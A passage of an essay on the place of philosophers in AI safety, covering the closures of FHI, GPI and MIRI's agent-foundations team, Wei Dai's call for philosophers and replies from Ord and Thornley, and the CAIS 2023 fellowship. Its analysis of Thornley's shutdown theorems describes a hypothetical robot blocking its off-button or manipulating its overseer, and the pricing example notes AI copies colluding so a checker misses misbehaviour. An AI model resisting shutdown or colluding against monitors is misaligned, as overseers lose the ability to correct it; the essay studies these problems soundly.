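Causation has a similar problem. On a simple reading of Pearl's models, anyone who could have warned the buyer about the brakes but didn't is a cause of the crash, because a warning would have prevented it. That includes the seller and every mechanic who ever looked at the car. Lawyers and philosophers want a narrower definition. A company that wrote the simple one into its rules would hold its assistant responsible for nearly everything.

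MIRI replies that it treats early formal versions as tools. Its researchers formalized parts of the self-modification problem to learn more about it, and did not claim to have solved the philosophical part. This fairly answers the charge of carelessness. A toy model can also expose a difficulty that informal discussion had missed, as the application of Löb's theorem did. But the reply holds only if somebody keeps comparing the mathematics with the original question, which is philosophical work.

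MIRI's recruiting is in some tension with its own view that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without losing something. If so, the second skill is the scarce one, and an institute that hires mainly for mathematical talent may still lack it. A good mathematician may have that skill, but a record of hard proofs isn't much evidence of it.

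### "Philosophy with a deadline"

Philosophers can usually leave a question open for the next generation, as they did with causation. Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline", which MIRI quotes, expresses the worry that AI takes this freedom away. Anyone who builds a machine that can improve itself beyond human control will have acted on some answer to the relevant philosophical questions, whether or not they thought about them. MIRI warns that a mistake then could be fatal.

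The phrase also suggests an order of work, based not on importance alone but on whether people need an answer before the machine exists and whether they could correct a wrong one afterwards. The question of how to build a system that accepts correction comes very early, because a good answer would let people repair mistakes about other things. How to act when people disagree about values also comes early, since the system will have to do something about it from the start. The question of whether numbers exist can wait, and perhaps the full truth about ethics can too, as long as nobody builds in a final answer that later generations can't change.

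This reasoning depends on knowing which questions can wait, but philosophical questions are often connected. Designers who put off the question of what consciousness is may find they have already decided how to treat systems that might be conscious.

A deadline also changes who is worth training. A new student may need six years or more to finish a doctorate in philosophy, so if advanced AI is four years away, only people who already have the training can help in time. A short course for them would be more useful than new doctoral places.

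### How the programmes ended

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising funds or hiring. Much of the 2018 grant, the largest donation in the faculty's history, went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process appointments and then froze them. As an example of the friction, Sandberg says it took 308 emails to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

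Most of this account comes from FHI's side. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* also attributes the closure to decisions by the faculty. The faculty has not made its reasons for the freeze public. The university called the closure a difficult decision and thanked the researchers. Sandberg accepts part of the blame, saying that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how others in Oxford would take its messages.

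MIRI closed its agent-foundations team because its leaders had lost hope in the work. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that they had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the team would leave at the end of that month. The leaders had considered and rejected both changing the team's focus and letting it continue as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella.

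In the discussion that followed, one reader asked why an organisation that wanted a long pause would stop supporting research that could make use of it. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and thought it good that agent foundations existed, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in that approach to keep paying for it. The answer is consistent, but the reader had a point, because if governments did agree to a pause, people who had kept working on these problems would be valuable, and training replacements takes years.

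A third institute, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), closed a year later. Oxford opened it in 2018, and it employed philosophers, economists and psychologists to study how to do the most good. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credits GPI's first director, Hilary Greaves, with building a community of academics around the subject. GPI held 20 academic workshops and ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers.

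Its philosophers also worked directly on AI safety. In 2024, Elliott Thornley published a paper on how to design an agent that doesn't resist being shut down. He then proposed a solution based on incomplete preferences, where for some pairs of options the agent neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. At a technical conference in 2025, he and four co-authors presented a way to train such agents. The project followed Muehlhauser's sequence on a small scale, starting with a philosopher's work.

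GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and its closing notice gives no reason. Open Philanthropy had supported it in February 2023 and later recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for its running costs. Money could still have been the cause despite this recent funding.

### Where the people and the posts went

FHI's governance team kept its jobs by leaving Oxford before the institute closed. Allan Dafoe started the team in 2017, and it became FHI's largest before it left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It is now the Centre for the Governance of AI. By 2025 it had about 40 full-time staff, as many as all of FHI at its peak, though most governance work is not philosophy.

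Bostrom left Oxford, while Toby Ord stayed. Owain Evans, who has a doctorate in philosophy and worked at FHI on how machines could learn human values, now runs Truthful AI, a small technical research group. Some former staff went to AI companies. In its closing statement, FHI said it expected its alumni to continue the research in Oxford and elsewhere, and noted that companies, government agencies and nonprofits now study topics once confined to the margins of a single philosophy department. GPI had spent its last years building a network of academics at other universities, whose jobs did not depend on GPI.

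Still, the posts were lost even when the people who held them found new work. FHI and GPI paid philosophers to follow a question across disciplines for years without teaching or building a product. A company or an ordinary department may give the same person much less time for such research. Nobody has published a list of where all the philosophers from the two institutes went, so the number who still work mainly on AI safety is unknown.

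MIRI changed the kinds of people it hired. MIRI (2024) planned to hire more communications specialists and technical governance researchers, and expected its spending to rise from $5.6 million in 2024 to between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025. The agent-foundations researchers had to raise their own money. A new body, AFFINE, applied for funding on behalf of several of them and received relatively little. Demski, who had worked on the theory of agents at MIRI for years, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Dealing with MIRI's decision and then looking for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year.

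## Wei Dai's call for philosophers and the answers philosophers gave

Wei Dai has asked for more philosophers in AI safety since at least 2019, though he isn't one. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, which introduces an interview with him, describes him as a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency systems. He has also written for many years, mostly on mailing lists and forums, about AI safety, decision theory and metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct). *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* starts with a mailing list in 1994 and includes his writing on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, from 2009.

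Dai made most of his case in two posts from 2019. In "The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty", he claimed that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and he described several ways this might happen. People could answer the questions first and build the answers into AI systems, work out what makes philosophical reasoning correct and build that in, or have the systems learn such reasoning from people. Humanity could also put off irreversible steps, such as colonising space, until it had thought for long enough. Dai considered all of these hard to achieve while developers compete, and concluded that the target for AI is smaller than it looks.

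The second post, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, grew out of a public question-and-answer session in August 2019 with William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. Dai asked MacAskill why so few people with doctorates in philosophy took part in technical alignment research. Dai knew of one doctoral student who did, and of Bostrom, who occasionally published something relevant. He then thought that philosophers might not know which problems they could help with, so he listed the ones that had come up in his own thinking.

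### What the work would be

The questions on the list fall into roughly four areas.

| Area | Questions |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Which theory of rational choice should an AI follow? How should it deal with other agents that can read its code, or with distant ones it will never meet? |
| Value and fairness | Does a universe that can hold more computation matter more? Should benefits count for less if they are far away in space or time? Who should receive the wealth that AI creates? How should an AI combine its users' preferences? |
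| Foundations of ethics | What is it for something to be right or rational, and does an AI need to understand that? What does a given alignment proposal assume about the nature of morality? |
| Philosophy itself | What makes philosophical reasoning correct, and could designers build it into an AI? Will AI speed up other fields more than philosophy? If people get a windfall from AI, will their own philosophical judgement lead them to use it well? |

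Three examples show what a philosopher's day-to-day work would be. The first is from decision theory. Suppose two firms each let a copy of the same AI system set their prices. If both copies keep prices high, each firm earns £3 million. If both cut prices, each earns £1 million. If only one cuts, its firm earns £5 million and the other firm earns nothing.

An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its choice will cause. One copy's choice has no effect on the other's, and cutting prices earns £5 million instead of £3 million if the other copy keeps prices high, or £1 million instead of nothing if the other cuts. Both copies therefore cut, and each firm earns £1 million. An agent following evidential decision theory treats its choice as evidence about everything else, including what its copy will do. Two identical programs with the same information will choose alike, so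 the agent compares £3 million with £1 million and keeps prices high.

Philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades. Dai complained that many of them ask mainly which theory fits our intuitions about how people should decide. He wanted them to ask what would happen if an AI followed each theory, and whether we would like the result. The answers can differ, so a designer might want a system to follow a theory of choice that most philosophers consider mistaken. In this case, the firms do better if their systems follow the evidential theory, but their customers pay more, because the two copies have in effect fixed prices without communicating. If one copy were doing a task and the other were checking it for misbehaviour, this silent cooperation would be more harmful, because the checker could let misbehaviour pass.

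The second example is how an AI should combine its users' preferences. Three councillors ask a shared assistant to choose one project, and rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Road | Library | Clinic |
| Ben | Library | Clinic | Road |
| Cara | Clinic | Road | Library |

Two of the three prefer the road to the library, two prefer the library to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the road. Whatever the assistant picks, a majority would rather have something else, and better data about what the councillors want would not remove the problem. If the assistant holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings of three or more options avoids every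 difficulty of this kind. The assistant could ask how strongly each councillor feels, but then it would need a way to compare Ann's feelings with Ben's, and the councillors would have a reason to exaggerate.

Dai called the third kind of work "metaethical policing". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true independently of what people think. The policing consists of finding the unstated metaethical assumptions in an alignment proposal and working out what would happen if they were false. A philosopher can do this without knowing which metaethical view is right. For instance, somebody might propose that an AI should do whatever its users would approve of after long reflection. If morality is simply what people would approve of on reflection, the proposal gives the AI the right goal, as long as different people end up approving of the same things.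 If moral truths hold regardless of what anyone approves of, people could reflect for years and still settle on something terrible, which the AI would then carry out.

MacAskill said that he really liked this item and wished philosophers did more of it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. Their approach is close to what Dai had in mind, because they develop their case across a wide range of technical, normative and metaethical approaches rather than assuming that one is correct.

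Readers who agreed with Dai that philosophers could help sometimes disagreed about which problems they could help with. One commenter on *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* had a list "almost entirely disjoint" from his. It began with what agency and goal-directed behaviour are, followed by a rigorous statement of why advanced AI would be dangerous. Dai doubted that philosophers had much to add about agency, because economists already find it useful to define a rational agent as one that maximises a utility function, a numerical score for how much it wants each outcome. The commenter thought such definitions weren't very helpful and that philosophers were the best people to replace them. Another reader most wanted to know when we should be sad if AI takes over and when we should be happy. Such disagreement would make it hard for an employer who hired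 a philosopher on these readers' advice to define the job.

### The argument in premises

Dai's posts and his later comments add up to an argument with four premises:

1. Whether advanced AI turns out well depends on how people, or AI systems, answer certain philosophical questions.
2. Nobody has settled those questions.
3. The people who build the systems mostly lack philosophical training, and hardly anyone who has it oversees their work.
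4. More philosophers would improve the answers, or at least show in time that the questions are still open.

If all four are true, AI safety has an unmet need for philosophers.

A weak form of the first premise is hard to deny, since designers act on some answer whether they mean to or not. Dai needs a stronger form, in which bad answers cause a disaster or a permanent loss. That depends on whether people could correct the answers later. One common reply to Dai is that people could, with help from AI systems that accept correction.

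One reader attacked the second premise. He argued that philosophers have already finished with several of the questions, including the nature of normativity, and just don't like the result. On his view, no ethical theory could ever be shown to be the correct one, and sending philosophers to look for it produces "sad miners". He admitted that many people would find this bold, and plenty of philosophers do think that some moral claims are objectively true. Even if he is right, the designers would still have to decide for themselves what the system does.

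MacAskill raised a different doubt in 2019, saying that philosophers were already working on many of the questions. He counted decision theory, infinite ethics, fair distribution, paternalism, metaphilosophy and normativity as more or less mainstream topics. Dai accepted this but wanted people to think about them specifically in the context of AI, as in the pricing example. He also wanted philosophers to tell alignment researchers which existing results they could use. This needs far fewer people than solving the problems would, and it might be a good first job for a philosopher new to AI safety.

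MacAskill also offered reasons for the low numbers. There are few philosophers in the world, most are busy with existing projects, and those sympathetic to effective altruism tended to think their skills were better suited to global priorities research. He guessed, from one or two brief impressions, that philosophers were not convinced by agent foundations and thought they would need a year of machine learning before they could contribute to anything else.

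At least one member of the effective altruism movement with a doctorate in philosophy had not realised that their background might help with alignment, and wrote to Dai privately to say so. Dai asked 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, to mention this option in its guide for philosophers, which suggested journalism and technology policy to those leaving academia. Arden Koehler, the guide's main author, made several changes. But she would not recommend individual grants, because she worried that they would encourage people who had failed to get a post to work independently, which she thought was rarely the right choice. Dai replied that a typical safety organisation might not hire someone with mainly a philosophical background until they had proved their value, and that independent work was how they could prove it. Both had a point, because philosophers needed to have done some safety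 research to get a post but had no sensible place to do it.

### Ord's answer: few would come, and few would listen

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published an essay, "How Well Does RL Scale?", on how much AI systems gain from more reinforcement learning. The essay prompted Dai to return to the subject after six years. He suggested that someone without Ord's philosophical training could have done this work instead.

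Ord said he had debated the same thing with himself. He was dividing his research time about evenly between essays on AI scaling and more philosophical work. The essays were in greater demand, and he could show progress on them more easily. He suspected the philosophy was generally more important, but his post at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative required him to produce research that an appreciable number of people found useful. Ord is one of the best-known philosophers in the field, yet demand still led him to spend about half of his research time on other work. This is only one case, but a less established philosopher would presumably feel more pressure to do the same.

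Dai then asked why so few philosophers worked in alignment or closely with alignment researchers. He could name only Amanda Askell at Anthropic. Askell writes in *About Me* that her doctorate was on infinite ethics, one of the headings on Dai's list. Since 2019, a few philosophers had told Dai that they found the list helpful or would think about working on some of the problems, but he knew of no concrete follow-up.

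That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Dai calls himself an outsider to academic philosophy and might not have heard if philosophers had taken up the problems. Dale and Saad's paper shows that some work of the right kind exists, and another philosopher in the discussion told him that Anthropic had at least a few philosophers working on alignment. Still, if a well-known list had led several people to start new projects, one of them would probably have written to its author.

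Dai compared the situation to building a particle collider or a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. He thought AI was worse off in two ways. Engineers have to learn physics, whereas he doubted that anyone requires alignment researchers to study ethics. Physicists have also settled a great deal that engineers can look up, but there is no settled ethics or metaphilosophy to teach.

The second difference weakens the comparison more than Dai allowed. A physicist is useful on a reactor because he can tell the engineers how hot the fuel will get. A philosopher who joins an AI company can often tell the engineers only that there are four competing answers, each with a serious objection. That is useful, particularly to an engineer who had assumed there was one answer, but it is a better argument for caution than for hiring many philosophers. Dai partly accepts this. He speculated that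 companies avoid philosophers because bioethics, which does have professional oversight of this kind, has gone badly, and gave the example of the ban on trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19. If that is the reason, he wrote, people should be shouting that civilisation isn't ready for AI, and companies shouldn't take it as permission to improvise.

Ord explained the low numbers by saying that about 99% of academic philosophers have never heard of these problems and would be unlikely to change subject if they had. He said it usually takes hours of conversation to have any chance of persuading someone to change their life's work, and that this is harder for someone outside the person's field. Among the few dozen philosophers who already engage with effective altruism or AI safety, he said, some hadn't seen Dai's list and some weren't convinced that its problems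 were the best use of their time.

This makes recruitment slow, but not prohibitively expensive. If a proper attempt to recruit one philosopher took ten hours, and one attempt in ten succeeded, twenty recruits would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. The ten hours and the success rate are invented, but a funder could afford even five times as much work.

Ord's other, more serious point was that he saw no credible signals that people in the field deeply wanted this work or would use it when they deployed AI. He thought they mostly didn't want it, and probably wouldn't use it unless the philosopher also put a lot of effort into meeting the right people and persuading them to take it seriously. This fits AE Studio's survey, in which alignment researchers welcomed other disciplines but were least enthusiastic about theoretical work.

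Ord's objection counts against the fourth premise, because an answer that nobody uses improves nothing. It doesn't affect the first two premises, and if anything it supports the third, since people in a field who don't want philosophical advice are unlikely to be getting much of it. But the objection applies much more to a professor who publishes a paper than to a philosopher inside a company who writes the rules a model trains on. Dai could keep his fourth premise by asking for philosophers in jobs where their conclusions can influence AI systems.

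### Thornley's answer: the questions are too hard

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who designed agents that don't resist being shut down, also replied to Dai. He had switched to AI safety full time. He agreed that many of the questions were important and that more people should work on them, but he objected that work on them makes almost no progress.

Thornley picked out seven questions from Dai's list that academic philosophers already discuss. He wrote that to understand any one of them, you have to read and think hard about at least ten papers, and probably many more. A real attempt at an answer would have to address everything people have already said about the question, and would probably need a book, which few people would read. Even then, you probably wouldn't be confident in your answer. If you were, other philosophers would raise a point you hadn't thought of, or would have different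 basic intuitions, and neither side could persuade the other.

His example was Derek Parfit, who spent decades trying to settle ethics and metaethics in *On What Matters*. Parfit tried hard to get other philosophers to agree with him, but very few did. Bernard Williams was among those he failed to persuade. In Thornley's telling, Williams lacked the concept of a normative reason (a consideration that counts in favour of doing something), and Parfit could do nothing to give it to him.

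In some areas philosophers have proved that every answer has an unpleasant consequence. Population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, is the standard example. Suppose a number represents how good a life is, and a number below zero means the life is not worth living. The total view adds these numbers up. It ranks 300,000 people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, above 1,000 people at level 100, because the first total is 300,000 and the second is 100,000. Most people find that ranking hard to accept.

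The average view avoids this result, since an average of 100 is higher than an average of 1, but it has another problem. If there are 100 people at level 100, adding 100 people at level 50, all with good lives, lowers the average to 75. Adding ten people at level −10, all with lives not worth living, lowers it only to 90. The average view therefore implies that it is better to create ten miserable people than a hundred contented ones.

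Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, proved several theorems showing that no theory can satisfy a handful of plausible conditions of this sort at once. Thornley explained in another discussion that weighting theories by how likely they are to be true, instead of committing to one, doesn't avoid the problem. If the weighted combination still ranks all populations from better to worse, it is itself a theory of the kind Arrhenius ruled out. Later theorems also cover rankings that leave some pairs of populations uncompared, or that are not transitive (where A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C).

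Thornley suspects that many other philosophical questions have no painless answers either. When he moved into AI, he seriously considered working on the questions on Dai's list, but chose his current research instead for these reasons. He also saw little interest among AI researchers in the existing philosophical work. If they wanted it, he thought, they would be discussing *On What Matters*.

Thornley agrees with Dai's second premise and uses it to argue against the fourth. If the questions are as hard as Dai says, a few dozen more philosophers will not answer them in the next several years. This seems right as an objection to expecting final answers, but it is less convincing as an objection to trying to improve the answers that companies use. A designer can learn from an impossibility theorem that a rule for valuing future populations will go wrong somewhere, and roughly where. That is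 a good reason not to let a powerful system act on any such rule without limits. Thornley also said that philosophers can be confident about small points, for example that one version of a view faces a fatal objection. Such a point matters a great deal to a company about to build that version into its product.

His own career is evidence too. When he turned to designing agents, he stopped working on the questions on Dai's list but kept doing philosophy. If other philosophers would do as well as he has, the field could use more of them, though perhaps not for the work Dai asked for.

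Another participant in the discussion argued instead that if the problems are hard, people need to slow down AI development to solve them in time. Dai had long argued the same thing, and was puzzled that philosophers who publish estimates of the risk from AI still put it at around 10% when so many of these questions were open. Thornley replied that he would count the difficulty as a reason to slow down if he thought that solving the problems beforehand would make the future much better. He didn't think so, mainly because he expected AI systems to help with them later.

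The reply that philosophy is hard defends Dai's worry but weakens his call for philosophers. Someone who wants a slowdown for that reason needs a few respected philosophers to say publicly that philosophy is hard, and then needs campaigners and diplomats. Dai also agreed with Thornley that many of the problems were very hard and that working on them was probably not the most valuable thing one more person could do. He had written the list in 2019, when he still hoped that a significant fraction of all philosophers would join in as AI came closer, or that a civilisation-wide effort would call on them and give them enough time and resources. He now thought that nearly the complete opposite had happened.

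### Making problems legible

A few days after this exchange, and partly in response to it, Dai published *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, so that they are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, until the problem is solved. One example is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that they may well release the system or allow its release anyway. Dai accepts that legibility comes in degrees.

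The distinction implies that even excellent safety research can make things worse. Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it has solved every problem its leaders can see. They see that the system sometimes helps people make weapons, which researchers will fix by 2030, but they don't see that it slowly distorts what its users care about, which would take until 2032 to fix. If more researchers join the first project and finish it in 2028, the company releases the system four years before the second problem would be solved, rather than two. If somebody instead gets the leaders to understand the second problem, they wait until 2032 to release it.

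Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems does little to reduce the risk of human extinction and may increase it, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He reached this conclusion after feeling "inexplicably bad" on hearing that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written on several of Dai's topics, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had repeatedly asked for this sort of move, but he realised that he had really wanted philosophers, and people generally, to work on the illegible problems, at first by explaining them to others.

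This version of the request answers Thornley and Ord better than the first did. Thornley's objection is much weaker here, because showing that a question is open is far easier than closing it, and a proof that every answer has a drawback helps show that it is open. Thornley agreed that the work would be valuable, though mainly because it would make people more likely to use future AI on these problems. Ord complained that philosophers have to spend great effort finding the right people and persuading them, but in this version that effort is part of the job. This also changes who is suited to the job. Graduate school trains philosophers to convince other philosophers, and someone who can do that may be very bad at holding a chief executive's attention.

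Several readers doubted that leaders delay releases because of known problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems despite problems that everyone can see, solving those problems doesn't speed up the release, and explaining others doesn't delay it. Dai replied that his argument still works if you replace "legible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to hold up a release". It does, but the philosopher's task becomes harder, because leaders have to understand the problem and also care about it enough to lose money.

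A reader applied the same doubt to Carlsmith. He argued that it was extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because the document describing how its model should behave was not good enough. Without Carlsmith, he said, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. That seems a fair reply in Carlsmith's case, and it may well apply to most philosophers who write rules for models. Someone else suggested that working at Anthropic was a good way to make illegible problems legible to the people there, and Dai said he hoped Carlsmith would do more of that.

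Dai himself raised a counterargument, which he attributed to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers may be unable to work on a problem that few people see, such as how to align systems much more capable than today's, until they have solved more visible problems in current models. Dai responded by asking whether there were even less visible problems that would be safer to aim for. That doesn't really answer the objection, since those problems might have prerequisites too.

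The hardest part is telling an illegible problem from an unimportant one, since decision-makers are unmoved by both. When a reader who raised this objection asked for concrete examples, Dai sent him the 2019 list and Thornley's remark about AI researchers' lack of appetite, which Dai took as a sign of illegibility. But researchers would also have no appetite for those questions if the questions didn't matter. The same reader worried that the post might draw scarce talent away from urgent problems and into "fruitless navel-gazing". Dai had at first avoided giving examples because he expected most people to misunderstand them or dismiss them as not real problems. That may be true, but it also leaves him no easy way to find out if he is wrong about an example.

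Wei Dai published a longer set of examples on 9 November, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that much of human morality may come from competition for status, which amplifies random parts of what people value, so an AI that faithfully served people's moral views could produce frightening results. Another is that enormous power gained through AI, for instance over a space colony or a vast virtual world, may corrupt people's values. A third is that AI systems may coordinate so well with one another that wealth and power concentrate in very few hands. A philosopher could examine the first fairly directly. The second needs historians and psychologists at least as much as philosophers, and the third looks more like economics.

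After listing the problems, Dai found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about explaining them to everyone who mattered, even with the greatest plausible effort. His fallback was to persuade decision-makers that there are probably important safety problems which neither they nor their advisers can see, so it is very risky to make big decisions based only on the ones they can. A few good communicators could deliver that message. But it would apply no matter how many problems a leader had already dealt with, so it wouldn't help her judge when it was reasonable to go ahead. For that, someone would have to identify the unseen problems and say how bad each could be, which for many of the problems on Dai's list would require knowing a lot of philosophy.

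## The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship of 2023

Ord thought it took hours of conversation to have any chance of moving a philosopher into AI safety. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks founded, instead paid a dozen academic philosophers to work on it full time in San Francisco for about seven months in 2023. That is nearly a quarter of the 50 philosophers in Ord's later guess, which may include some of them. The fellowship remains the most direct attempt to bring academic philosophers into the field.

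### What the Center offered

*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in philosophy a $60,000 grant, coverage of student fees and a housing stipend for work from January to August 2023. Professors also took part, according to the introduction to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of drafts that the fellows posted online for comment.

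In the comments under *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, one interested reader was unsure about taking seven months off a doctorate. The organisers confirmed that fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. This is a drawback for young philosophers, who need publications in their own specialism to get an academic post. Another reader regretted that people who were good at philosophy but had never studied it formally could not apply. The organisers said they would consider an undergraduate with significant research experience, but mainly wanted people who had doctorates or were working towards them.

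The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* gives a three-step theory of how philosophers help. They find a place where the safety literature is conceptually unclear, clarify it using careful analysis and existing philosophical work, and publish the result so that researchers and decision-makers can reassess their strategies. Suppose one team says a model is seeking power whenever it copies itself to another computer, while a second team says so only if the model gains control over people. Their results could seem to conflict because they measured different things. A philosopher who separates the two meanings early saves both teams some work. But the third step depends on the teams reading the published work, and Ord doubted that they would.

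Nine of the programme's 13 guest speakers came from philosophy or ethics, including Hilary Greaves, Shelly Kagan and Peter Railton. The other four were machine-learning researchers: Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah from DeepMind, Jacob Steinhardt from Berkeley and David Krueger from Cambridge. The balance is a little surprising for a course meant to teach philosophers about AI safety, although the fellows also worked every day in the offices of an organisation that does technical research.

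Dai read the announcement and suggested his 2019 list to the organisers, with metaphilosophy at the top. None of the titles in the Center's news about the fellowship is about metaphilosophy. The fellows mostly wrote about corrigible systems, the goals that AI agents might have, and conflict among several powerful systems. These subjects are closer to what Dai's readers wanted from philosophers than to what he wanted.

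### What it cost and what it produced

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) dates the award to February 2023, shortly after the programme began. The grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well a system copes with inputs designed to make it fail) and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

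The Center at first counted 18 original papers, or about $80,000 of the grant per paper. This is an upper bound on the grant money spent per paper, because some of the grant went to the workshop and the prizes, and because the fellows went on writing. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) reported 21 papers by December 2023, which lowers the figure to about $68,000. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety wrote of more than 25 papers, or less than $58,000 each. The full cost per paper could be higher than any of these figures if the Center also used other money, for instance to pay the programme's staff.

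If each of the twelve fellows received $60,000, the stipends totaled $720,000, about half the grant. The rest had to cover student fees, housing, the workshop, the prizes and any other expenses the Center charged to the grant.

A funder can learn very little about value from the cost per paper. Jacqueline Harding, William D'Alessandro, Nicholas Laskowski and Robert Long argue in one of the papers that language models cannot replace human participants in research. Psychologists may find the paper useful, but it has little to do with preventing harm from AI. A proof that a popular safety proposal cannot work would also count as one paper. And if a fellow spends the next thirty years teaching students about AI safety, a count of papers from 2023 will leave out most of the benefit.

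The Center also wanted to interest philosophers outside the cohort. Fellows received $50,000 to run a workshop connecting technical and conceptual researchers, and started three workshops at leading philosophy conferences. They also wrote for newspapers, and Nathaniel Sharadin argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that most AI research shouldn't be publicly released. This was close to the explaining that Dai later asked philosophers to do.

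The fellowship's most useful product for other philosophers may be a special issue on AI safety of *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal. Hendrycks edited it with Cameron Kirk-Giannini, one of the fellows. They called for papers in June 2023, with a deadline of 1 November, and received more than 30. Even if the fellows had submitted all 21 of their papers, about ten would have come from other people, and the real number was probably much higher. Philosophy hiring committees care a lot about articles in journals like this one, so the issue gave people a way to work on AI safety without damaging their careers. It later published several of the fellows' papers, but because the editors were a fellow and the head of the Center, the publication of those papers is weaker evidence of outside approval than usual.

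### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Elliott Thornley, who later told Dai that most of the questions on his list were too hard, was one of the fellows. In October 2023 he released a draft called *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*. It takes up a problem from the 2015 paper on corrigibility that Armstrong wrote with three people from MIRI. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when a person presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals well. Each requirement is easy to meet on its own, and a machine that does nothing meets the first two.

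Suppose a warehouse robot wants to sort as many parcels as possible. It will have sorted 300 by noon, when the manager may shut it down. If she doesn't, it will have sorted 500 by evening. During the morning, the robot can block the shutdown button.

Thornley's first theorem assumes, roughly, that the agent meets four conditions:

- it prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better, other things being equal;
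- it plans ahead, taking its own later choices into account;
- it doesn't mind interfering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows;
- its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.

Although none of these looks dangerous, together they imply that the agent will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between what happens when someone presses it and what happens when nobody does. The robot prefers 500 parcels to 300, so it blocks the button. If the designers then give it a large bonus for being shut down, it prefers shutdown and has a reason to make the manager press the button, perhaps by throwing parcels about.

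Setting the bonus so that the two outcomes balance exactly is a fragile remedy, as Thornley's second theorem shows. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which means that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or counts them as exactly equal. If the designers make shutdown at noon with 300 parcels exactly as good for the robot as carrying on to 500, a single extra parcel from a late van upsets the balance. The robot prefers 501 parcels to 500, and 500 is as good as shutdown, so it now prefers carrying on to shutdown and blocks the button. A useful agent must notice such differences, so it will have a reason to interfere in many situations.

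The third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the button. Suppose the robot values a day's work at 1, and each future day at a fixed fraction of the day before it. If the fraction is one half, all the days from tomorrow onwards are worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... = 1, so the robot would give up one day's worth of value to avoid permanent shutdown tonight. For a more patient robot with a fraction of 0.9, the future is worth 9, and at 0.99 it is worth 99. Companies want patient agents because impatient ones are bad at long projects.

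These results rule out many designs and suggest where to look for one that works. Thornley's later proposal gives up completeness. His agent has no preference between being shut down early and late, and a small improvement to either option doesn't create one. Similarly, someone torn between careers in law and music may still be torn if the law firm offers an extra £100 a year. Such an agent has no preference about the button, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it.

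Many safety researchers would have rejected the proposal immediately, because they believed that gaps in an agent's preferences let others exploit it. The robot in this example has no preference between sorting 300 parcels before an early shutdown and sorting 500 before a late one, or between sorting those 500 and sorting 290 before an early shutdown. Someone could get it to swap the first outcome for the second, and then the second for the third, leaving it with an early shutdown and ten fewer parcels sorted. People in the field often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that a capable agent must therefore have complete preferences and maximise expected utility.

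In *There are No Coherence Theorems* (February 2023), Thornley argued that the theorems people cited do not prove this. The robot can avoid the loss by following a rule never to accept anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When someone offers it 290 parcels, it remembers giving up 300 and refuses. This removes a supposed proof that no capable agent could have the preferences he wants, though it doesn't show that training would produce an agent that follows such a rule. Finding a gap in this kind of argument is ordinary work for a decision theorist.

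### Gallow on whether AI would seek power

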